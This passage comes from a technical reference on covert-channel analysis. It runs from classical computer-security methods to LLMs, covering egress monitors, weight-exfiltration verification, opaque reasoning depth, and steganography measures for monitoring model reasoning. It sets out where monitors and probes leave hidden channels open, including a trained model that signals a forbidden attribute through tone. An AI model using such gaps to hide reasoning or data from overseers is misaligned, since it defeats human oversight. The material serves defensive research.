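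The file lock is a storage channel, in which one program changes something the system stores and another detects the change. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, gives the example of two programs that share a processor. At agreed moments, the sender runs to signal a 1 and sleeps to signal a 0. The receiver can't run at the same time as the sender, so it learns the bit from whether it had to wait. Gligor keeps the two categories for practical reasons but sees no fundamental difference between them.

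### Listing who can change and read what

A covert-channel analysis begins with a search for shared resources. Richard Kemmerer proposed a systematic way to do this in 1983, the shared-resource matrix:

1. List every operation that a program can ask the system to perform.
2. Draw a table with a row for each operation and a column for each shared item. Write R where the operation reads the item and M where it modifies it.
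3. Add indirect reads. If an operation reads one item, and the system changes that item according to a second, the operation also reads the second.
4. In each column that has both an R and an M, check whether one program could modify the item and another read it in a direction that the security policy forbids.
5. For each channel that remains, look for a realistic sequence of steps by which two programs could use it.

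Here is a simplified matrix for the file lock. It assumes that the system also counts failed attempts to open the file for writing and shows the count to anyone who asks.

| Operation | File contents | File lock | Failure count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for reading | | R, M | |
| Read | R | | |
| Open for writing | | R, M | R, M |
| Write | M | | |
| Close | | M | |
| Show the count | | (R) | R |

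The contents column has an R and an M, but only the owner can write, so information flows from the owner to the tax program, which the policy allows. The lock column is the problem, because the tax program modifies the lock by opening the file for reading, and the owner reads the lock by trying to open the file for writing. Step 3 adds the R in brackets. The count rises only when the lock blocks a writer, so anyone who sees the count learns something about the lock.

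The matrix can be incomplete if the list of operations and items behind it is incomplete. Gligor compared a matrix for a version of Unix, built from its reference manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code. For one shared variable, the matrix omitted about half of the relevant operations. Other methods produce false alarms. One that traces information through a program's specification statement by statement flagged 68 suspicious flows in a secure Honeywell system, of which only 14 produced covert channels. Lampson had already doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

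### Noninterference

None of this searching would be necessary if a designer could prove that one program has no effect on what another sees. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave this property a precise form in 1982 and called it noninterference. Let w be a sequence of inputs to the system that ends with one from program Y, and let Y(w) be the output Y gets in return. Let w/X be the same sequence with every input from program X deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if, for every such sequence,

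Y(w) = Y(w/X)

The file lock fails this test. Let w consist of two inputs, where the tax program first opens the file and the owner then tries to open it for writing. The owner gets an error, but without the first input the owner's attempt succeeds. The outputs differ, so the tax program interferes with the owner.

The definition covers whole histories because a system might hold back X's input and reveal it to Y much later. Nobody can check every history one by one, but Goguen and Meseguer proved that a step-by-step check is enough. The designer has to show that after each input from X, Y can't distinguish the system's new state from the previous one, either immediately or through anything Y does later.

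Gligor considers the method best suited to proving that trusted programs are isolated from one another, and less suited to the core of an operating system, where programs share many variables. It needs a formal specification or the source code, and for a large system the proof is too much work to do by hand. A proof covers only the outputs that the specification describes, so if the specification leaves out how long operations take, a system that passes the proof can still have a timing channel.

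### Estimating capacity

Since most real systems do not achieve noninterference, analysts estimate how fast each channel could leak. Gligor works through an example in Secure Xenix, a version of Unix with extra security controls. The sender signals a bit by either filling the system's table of files in use or leaving a slot free, and the receiver reads the bit by trying to open a file. Setting the bit takes 3.05 milliseconds on average, reading it and preparing for the next takes 12.1, and switching between the two programs takes 3 milliseconds each way. Each bit therefore takes about 21 milliseconds, so the channel carries roughly 47 bits per second. A similar channel that uses directories carries only about half a bit per second, because one of its operations takes about three seconds.

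These estimates assume that no other program is running, since the aim is to find the maximum. Other programs add noise. Suppose that each use of a channel carries one bit, and that noise randomly flips it with probability p. Claude Shannon's information theory gives the capacity per use as

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver is about whether a given bit was flipped. With no flips, H is 0 and each use of the channel carries a full bit. With 11% flips, H is about 0.5, so the capacity falls by about half. The loss is much larger than 11% because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong, so the sender has to add enough redundancy to correct them. With 50% flips, the received bits are unrelated to the sent ones and the capacity is zero.

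If two programs can send ten bits a second through the channel, flipping 11% of them at random leaves a capacity of 5 bits per second. Reducing that to 1 bit per second requires C = 0.1 and so H(p) = 0.9, which means flipping about 32% of the bits. Reducing it to 0.1 bits per second means flipping about 44%. Noise has to be very heavy to make a channel slow, and some capacity remains unless half the bits are flipped. Lampson similarly noted that when a program signals through its effect on the system's performance, a suitable code gets the information through reliably however small the effect is, although the rate may be very low.

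### Closing, narrowing and auditing

Lampson closed the file-lock channel by having the system give the tax program a copy of any file that the owner tries to write to while the program is reading it. The program continues with the copy, and the owner's attempt succeeds whether or not the program has the file open, so the owner can no longer learn anything by counting failed attempts.

Other channels are harder to close efficiently. A system can give each level of secrecy its own share of memory, for instance, but some shares may then go unused while others are full. When closing a channel would be too inefficient, Lampson suggests limiting its capacity instead, for customers who can accept some leakage.

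Adding noise works best where honest programs don't need an exact value. A file lock that gave the wrong answer a third of the time would be useless, but few programs depend on which identification number the system assigns them. Many systems assign these numbers in increasing order, so a receiver can start two programs and tell from their numbers whether the sender started another in between. Gligor puts the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems, and reports that assigning the numbers at random can make it negligible with almost no downside. For channels that depend on filling a table, designers can delay the error message, which honest programs rarely see but the covert receiver needs in order to read the bits.

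The remaining option is to audit the channel, recording its use so that the risk of discovery deters people. An audit log can't reveal what leaked if the sender encrypted it first. Covert use is also hard to distinguish from honest use, because many operations serve both purposes. Gligor considers auditing impractical for some timing channels.

### The Orange Book thresholds

In 1985 the US Department of Defense adopted the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, better known as the Orange Book, as its standard for secure computers. For the higher security classes, developers had to search for covert channels and determine the maximum rate of each one they found. A guideline in the Orange Book gave three reference points for systems that hold classified or sensitive information at several levels:

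- A rate above 100 bits per second counts as high. Many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and a computer that leaks as fast as an ordinary device prints can hardly be called secure.
- A maximum rate below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings.
- Where possible, administrators should be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

Evaluators accepted slow channels because these were often built deep into a system's design. Removing them could be expensive, and many ways of slowing them also slowed the computer for legitimate users. Where developers could not reasonably slow a channel below 1 bit per second, auditing at least let administrators detect a serious leak and respond.

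Gligor points out that no specific policy justified the values of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, and argues that the right limit depends on what the system protects. For example, a system might hold up to 10,000 satellite images and have a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the Orange Book's "high" rate. Leaking one image of 512 by 512 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, would take about 200 seconds. In an hour the sender could leak 18 images, less than 0.2% of a full collection, and would run a good chance of being caught.

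Even at 0.1 bits per second, a rate at which the guideline did not recommend auditing, a 64-bit encryption key leaks in under 11 minutes. If the key stays in use for an eight-hour session, it is exposed for most of that time. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second in this case, so that the key expires before the last bit arrives.

### A budget for each destination

An AI agent that sends messages raises the confinement problem again. An instruction planted in a web page might lead the agent to hide private data in a harmless-looking message to a permitted recipient. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that checks every outgoing message for places where data could be hidden. Metere works for Enclawed, the monitor's vendor.

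Some stages of the monitor rewrite the message to destroy possible hiding places, for example by removing invisible characters or putting data fields into a standard order. Another stage estimates how many hidden bits the message could still carry and subtracts them from a budget for that destination, which refills at a fixed rate. Suppose the budget holds 600 bits and refills at 1 bit per second. Base64 encoding uses 64 symbols, so each character can carry up to 6 bits, and a block of 100 characters would use up the whole budget. The monitor would then delay or cancel further suspicious messages to that destination until the budget had refilled ten minutes later.

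Metere intends the estimates to be too high, which is safer for security but means that an ordinary attachment can use up the budget. The estimating stage looks for encoded blocks and unusually random text, so a secret hidden in the choice between ordinary synonyms might use little or none of the budget.

To measure what still gets through, Metere built 15 working encoders for text, images and sound, each with a matching decoder. An encoder hides random bits X in a message, the monitor processes the message, and the decoder produces its best guess Y. The residual capacity is the mutual information between the two,

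I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

with a standard correction for small samples. A simpler method would put the decoder's error rate into Shannon's formula, but this can never show that a channel is fully closed. Suppose the monitor has destroyed the hidden data and the decoder always answers 0. In a finite test it might happen to be right 48% of the time, and 1 − H(0.48) is about 0.001 bits, although nothing got through. Mutual information gives exactly zero here, because a constant answer doesn't depend on X.

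With every stage active, all the text channels had zero residual capacity over 20 trials each. With the default settings, capacity fell by only 60.2% on average. By default, the monitor makes only changes that should never harm a legitimate message, and logs the rest. It flagged data hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and base64 blocks in every trial, but let all of it through.

Message timing needed the strictest controls. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of that channel open, while sending at a fixed pace closed it but delayed messages. An agent can also signal through the overall brightness of each image it sends. This channel can't be closed, because giving every image the same brightness would ruin them. The monitor therefore allows only eight brightness levels, which limits the channel to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image.

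A residual capacity of zero means that the tested encoders failed, whereas the Orange Book asked for the maximum rate of each channel. An encoder that nobody has tried might still work, and Metere expects users to add new ones for their own field. Even a perfect monitor would leave the agent one bit, because the agent can always choose whether to send a message.

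## Applying covert-channel bounds to a model's own positions

Kemmerer's shared-resource matrix can also describe the inside of a model, where the shared resources are the items that pass information between token positions. The matrix below is original to this reference and does not come from a published analysis. R and M again stand for reading and modifying. The last three rows are monitors, and brackets mark what a monitor reads only indirectly.

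| Operation | Token | Residual stream | Cached keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup | R | M | |
| Attention, within a position | | R, M | R, M |
| Attention, from a later position | | | R |
| Feed-forward block | | R, M | |
| Sampling | M | R | |
| Text monitor | R | (R) | (R) |
| Last-token probe | (R) | R, at one position | (R) |
| Full-sequence probe | (R) | R, at every position | (R) |

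Every column has an R and an M, so each item can carry information. The bracketed entries are easy to overrate because the reads are indirect. A text monitor reads the residual stream only through its effect on sampling, and a last-token probe reads the cache only through whatever attention may have copied from it. The matrix shows that some information can arrive this way, but not how much.

None of the monitors reads the cache directly. A full-sequence probe doesn't lose any information from this at the layer it reads, because the model computes that layer's keys and values from the same residual stream. But even though it covers every position, it can miss what the model computes in higher layers. Suppose a model has 60 layers and the probe reads layer 30. If the model works something out at a full stop in layer 40, later positions can use it in the answer, but it can't appear in any layer-30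 state until the model has written something that depends on it. In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens showed the two atomic numbers most clearly at layers 50 and 51, although a trained probe might have found them in earlier layers.

### How much each item could hold

In DeepSeek V3, a token carries at most 17 bits, while the state at one position has 112,000 bits of raw storage at each layer. But later positions read the cache, which DeepSeek V3 compresses. The model's published configuration caches 576 numbers per position at each layer. Of these, 512 are a compressed source for all the heads' keys and values, and the other 64 are a key that also encodes position. At 16 bits per number, the cache holds 9,216 bits per position at each layer, which is about a twelfth of the state's raw storage but still more than 500 times the maximum for a token.

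The text also limits how much information the state can hold. If the weights are fixed and rounding differences are ignored, the state at position t depends only on the first t tokens, so it can't hold more than 17t bits about them. At the end of the four-token Colosseum prompt, the limit is 68 bits, regardless of the vector's length. The capacity of the compressed cache at a single layer becomes the tighter limit only after about 540 tokens, and that of the full state only after about 6,600.

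Counting bits is a problem here because, by Gao's argument, the states contain no additional information for someone with the whole text, the weights and unlimited computing time. For example, the question about tungsten doesn't mention 74, but such a reader could get it from the weights. A count of bits is more informative when the reader lacks part of the text, such as a block that MEMENTO has deleted.

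### From probe accuracy to a minimum number of bits

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the accuracy of a guess into a minimum amount of information. Let X be one digit of the passcode that Kontonis and colleagues planted, Y the states their probe read, and e the probe's error rate. If all ten digits are equally likely, then

I(X;Y) ≥ log₂ 10 − H(e) − e log₂ 9

The first term is the 3.32 bits of uncertainty about a digit before anyone looks at the states. H(e) is the uncertainty about whether the probe's guess is right, and the last term accounts for uncertainty among the nine other digits when the guess is wrong. If the probe guesses at random, e is 0.9 and the minimum is zero.

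For Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy of 65.2% at the second summary implies at least 1.3 bits of information per digit, and its 26.7% at the third implies at least 0.16. For Qwen3-32B, the minimums are 1.5 and 0.10. If the five digits are also independent, their minimums can be added, so Qwen3-8B's states held at least 6.4 of the passcode's 16.6 bits at the second summary and at least 0.8 at the third. These totals cover the summary's tokens at the two layers the probe read, not a single position.

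A security guarantee needs an upper bound on how much information the states hold, but probes can only establish a lower bound. Here the lower bound is a few bits, while the upper bound is thousands of bits per position and layer. Probes can also fail when something is optimised against them, which is another reason not to treat a low reading as an upper bound.

### Upper bounds on the output

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) derives a maximum for one column of the matrix, the sampled token. The paper considers an attacker who controls a company's model server and hides the model's weights in ordinary-looking replies. As a defence, a separate system logs every request and reply with the random seed used for sampling, and a trusted machine reruns a random selection of the requests.

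With the same seed, a rerun almost always produces the same tokens, apart from small rounding differences. Let A_t be the set of tokens that the verifier would accept at position t. A reply that raises no alarm can then carry at most

log₂ |A_1| + log₂ |A_2| + … bits

A position with one acceptable token carries no information, and a position with two carries one bit. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of positions allow a choice. If each of these has two acceptable tokens, the limit averages 0.02 bits per token instead of 17.

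The practical scheme also accepts some unlikely tokens, so its limit is looser. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's replies to 500 ordinary prompts, it limited the information that could leak to less than 0.5% of what the replies could otherwise carry. The paper estimates that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. It gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, and it leaves open how much an attacker could gain with specially chosen prompts. The scheme also assumes that the logs and the verifier are trustworthy and that nothing leaks by other routes, such as timing.

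This approach works because the verifier has an honest run to compare with. As Rinberg and colleagues note, it offers no protection if the model reveals the information as part of its normal behaviour, since the trusted machine would then produce the same tokens. It also can't limit what a model stores at a full stop, because a rerun would reproduce the same state.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) concludes that verification can limit the output channel but can't close it, even against an attacker on the server. The paper's monitor accumulates evidence across replies while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1% or less. Some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token still went undetected for 250 replies. That rate may be too slow to leak a whole model, but at 0.03 bits per token, a 64-bit key leaks in about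 2,100 tokens.

### Counting steps instead of bits

The number of steps a model can take without writing anything may matter more for hidden reasoning than the amount it can store. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of dependent operations between points that people can read, such as tokens. An operation on two numbers counts as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

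Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so that the measure doesn't depend on how engineers wrote the code. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, their upper bounds range from 4,490 steps for the model with one billion parameters to 11,662 for the model with 27 billion.

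The table shows how the depth grows with the number of layers (L), tokens (T) and hidden reasoning steps (H), and with the length of each state (D).

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that feeds back its final state instead of a token | L H (log T + log D) |
| Model with lasting, unreadable memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

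In a standard transformer, extra positions add very little depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

depth ≈ L (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 60 layers, states of 7,000 numbers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 10 + 17) = 4,740 steps. Adding 100 dots raises it by 60 steps, or about 1%, which agrees with the theoretical limit on filler tokens. The states that MEMENTO keeps don't add depth either, because a later position reads each cached entry at the layer that produced it and can only pass the information upwards. MEMENTO's summaries can therefore leak the contents of a deleted block without giving the model a longer chain of hidden steps.

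The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes a passage by repeatedly revising all of it. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if its intermediate states count as readable. If they don't, the depth is roughly 48 times as large, because the model takes 48 revision steps.

Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that developers can apply before training. A token counts as readable if the model first learned it from human-readable material, nobody has added outputs that lack a human-readable meaning, and nobody has altered the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. By this rule, the tokens in an illegible chain of thought count as readable, and so do those in a row of dots. The rule is based on changes in architecture, not on whether a particular text reveals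 anything.

They also considered a rule based only on how many bits a model outputs at a time. But one run through the layers could compute thousands of bits and store them in the cache, and later runs could output them a few at a time with almost no further work. Limiting each output would then do little to limit the computation behind it.

By their count, no open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 steps, whereas a model that fed its states back 1,000 times would have 1,000 times the depth of a single run. Smaller differences in step count can be misleading. For example, about 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's steps come from repeatedly rescaling groups of 16 numbers, which can't amount to dangerous reasoning.

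Depth is also a poor measure of how much a model accomplishes in each step. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra might still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. That would be a much smaller increase than the almost sevenfold one in AISI's test of reasoning without written steps.

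### Remedies and their costs

Computer security closes a channel, narrows it or audits it. The table lists the equivalents for a model's positions.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Known cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block attention to a span | Tested in MEMENTO | 2.6 points of accuracy on the 2026 AIME for Qwen3-32B | Whatever later states have already absorbed |
| Remove filler | Tested only as the baseline in filler experiments | 3 to 30 points on DeepSeek V3, depending on the task | Anything stored at ordinary tokens |
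| Recompute states from the text | Tested in MEMENTO | 15.3 points on the 2024 AIME for Qwen3-8B | Anything the wording carries |
| Add noise to the states | No test in these studies | Unknown | Depends on the strength of the noise |
| Read every position | Tested on filler tokens | Small for a linear probe, large for a full decoder | Anything the reader can't decode |

Blocking attention has little downside, but the passcode can still be partly read from the summary's states. Preventing the summary from attending to the block would stop this leak, but the model could then no longer write the summary.

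An operator who controls the prompt can easily remove filler. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, with filler, DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 72% of questions that required adding a number to a recalled fact, compared with 54% without it. Filler is harder to remove when the model produces it, as Kimi K2.5 did in 71% of attempts when the prompt contained examples and told it not to reason in words.

Recomputing the states from the question and the summaries provides an actual upper bound, because any information the model still has about a deleted block must then have come through the summary text. An average summary has 194 tokens, so at 17 bits per token it can carry at most about 3,300 bits. Recomputing lowers accuracy, which is a bigger drawback than the moderate amount of extra computation. A typical trace has nine or ten summaries, and rereading all the earlier ones after each new summary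 comes to about 9,000 to 11,000 tokens, plus the question each time. The model generates nearly 13,000 tokens in the same trace, and reading is faster than generating.

The wording of the reasoning could still carry information that a reader overlooks. Sheffield and colleagues discuss having another model paraphrase the reasoning after every step or every few steps, which would scramble information carried by the choice of words. They expect this to make models much more expensive to run, partly because the cached states would no longer match the text. Paraphrasing too rarely would be ineffective, since a model could finish its hidden reasoning between two paraphrases and then state the result plainly.

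Noise would have to be very strong. If random noise of power N is added to a number whose signal has power S, that number can carry at most

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

bits. With noise as strong as the signal, a state of 7,000 numbers could still carry 3,500 bits. To bring it down to a token's 17 bits, the noise would need about 300 times the power of the signal, and the operator would have to add it at every layer that later positions can read. A model could hardly work under those conditions, because it uses the same numbers for its ordinary computation.

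The computation needed to read every position depends on the method. A linear probe on one layer needs about 7,000 multiplications per position. Brauer and colleagues' decoder applies the logit lens at 31 layers, which takes about 28 billion. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so running it takes a similar number of multiplications. Applying the decoder to every position would therefore add roughly three quarters to the computation needed to run the model, not counting the judge's computation. Like an audit log, reading also leaves the channel open and doesn't limit what the model passes through it.

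### Where the analogy strains

In Lampson's example, the tax program and its owner are separate parties with different rights. When a model passes information from one token position to another, the sender and receiver are the same model with the same weights, so the channel requires no secret agreement that an investigator could discover.

The path between positions is also legitimate. Kemmerer's method is used to find flows that the security policy forbids, but attention is meant to carry information between positions, and no policy forbids a full stop from affecting an answer. Noninterference between the question and the answer would be the wrong requirement, since it would mean that deleting the question never changes the answer. An auditor therefore has to object to particular content, or to content that the overseer can't read, rather than to the flow itself.

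The number of bits also doesn't measure harm. Whether a model thinks it is being tested is a single bit, and so is a decision to approve or refuse a request. A limit of 100 bits would allow both, while thousands of bits about the layout of a table might be harmless. Gligor made the same point about computers by comparing satellite images with an encryption key.

### Defining hidden content by its usefulness

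In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) study steganography, which means hiding information in a message that looks innocent. They measure whether the message helps one reader more than another, rather than counting bits. They don't use the classical test, which compares a suspicious message with normal ones, because nobody has a collection of model reasoning known to be free of hidden content.

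An auditor chooses a task with input X, correct answer Y and a way of scoring answers, such as accuracy. The receiver may know the hidden code, while the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. For each of them, the usable information in a message Z is the improvement in the best achievable score:

I(Z → Y) = score with X and Z − score with X alone

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers, and the normalised gap expresses it as a share of the receiver's benefit:

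Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Δ / I_receiver = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

This handles information that is present but out of reach in practice. An encrypted text contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Similarly, an overseer could recompute a model's hidden states but might not understand them.

Anwar and colleagues deliberately encoded the reasoning in their experiments. In one, they trained three versions of a model to track a series of coin flips. The first reasoned in plain words, the second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The third version's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 points and the second version's by 37, so the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. With the first version as the sentinel instead of the second, the gap was 0.92.

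When the version with two codewords was the receiver and the plain version was the sentinel, the gap was 0.70. The sentinel also lacked two codewords in the case with a gap of 0.29, so the number of unknown words doesn't predict how much a reader will miss. Giving a sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap, as the sentinel increasingly worked out the code. A gap near zero therefore means only that the chosen sentinel could use the message about as well as the receiver.

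The choice of task matters just as much. Anwar and colleagues encoded the words of some reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve the original problem, because the numbers were enough to solve it. The gap rose sharply when the task was to find remarks about being evaluated, which the researchers had inserted as words.

Another experiment shows that a message can be harmful even when the gap is zero. A model summarised loan applications and then decided them from its own summaries. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The researchers rewarded the model for conveying this through a negative or positive tone and penalised any mention of nationality. An untrained model could use the tone to predict the decision as accurately as the trained one, at 88%. The summaries therefore weren't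 steganographic by this definition, but a person who checked them only for mentions of nationality would have found nothing wrong.

The method requires an auditor to intercept the message, replay it to both readers and observe its effect within the test. A developer could do this with cached states as well as text, although Anwar and colleagues tested only text. MEMENTO's restart experiment is close to such a test. The model with its original states can be treated as the receiver, and the same model with states rebuilt from the words as the sentinel. Both would score the same without any summaries, so those baseline scores cancel out and the gap is 66.1 − 50.8 = 15.3 points. Part of this gap may arise because the rebuilt states are unfamiliar to the model.

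On the passcode task, the gap between the probe and a reader of the words is about 55 points at the second summary. But that gap is measured with the probe as the receiver, and it might be zero if the model were the receiver.
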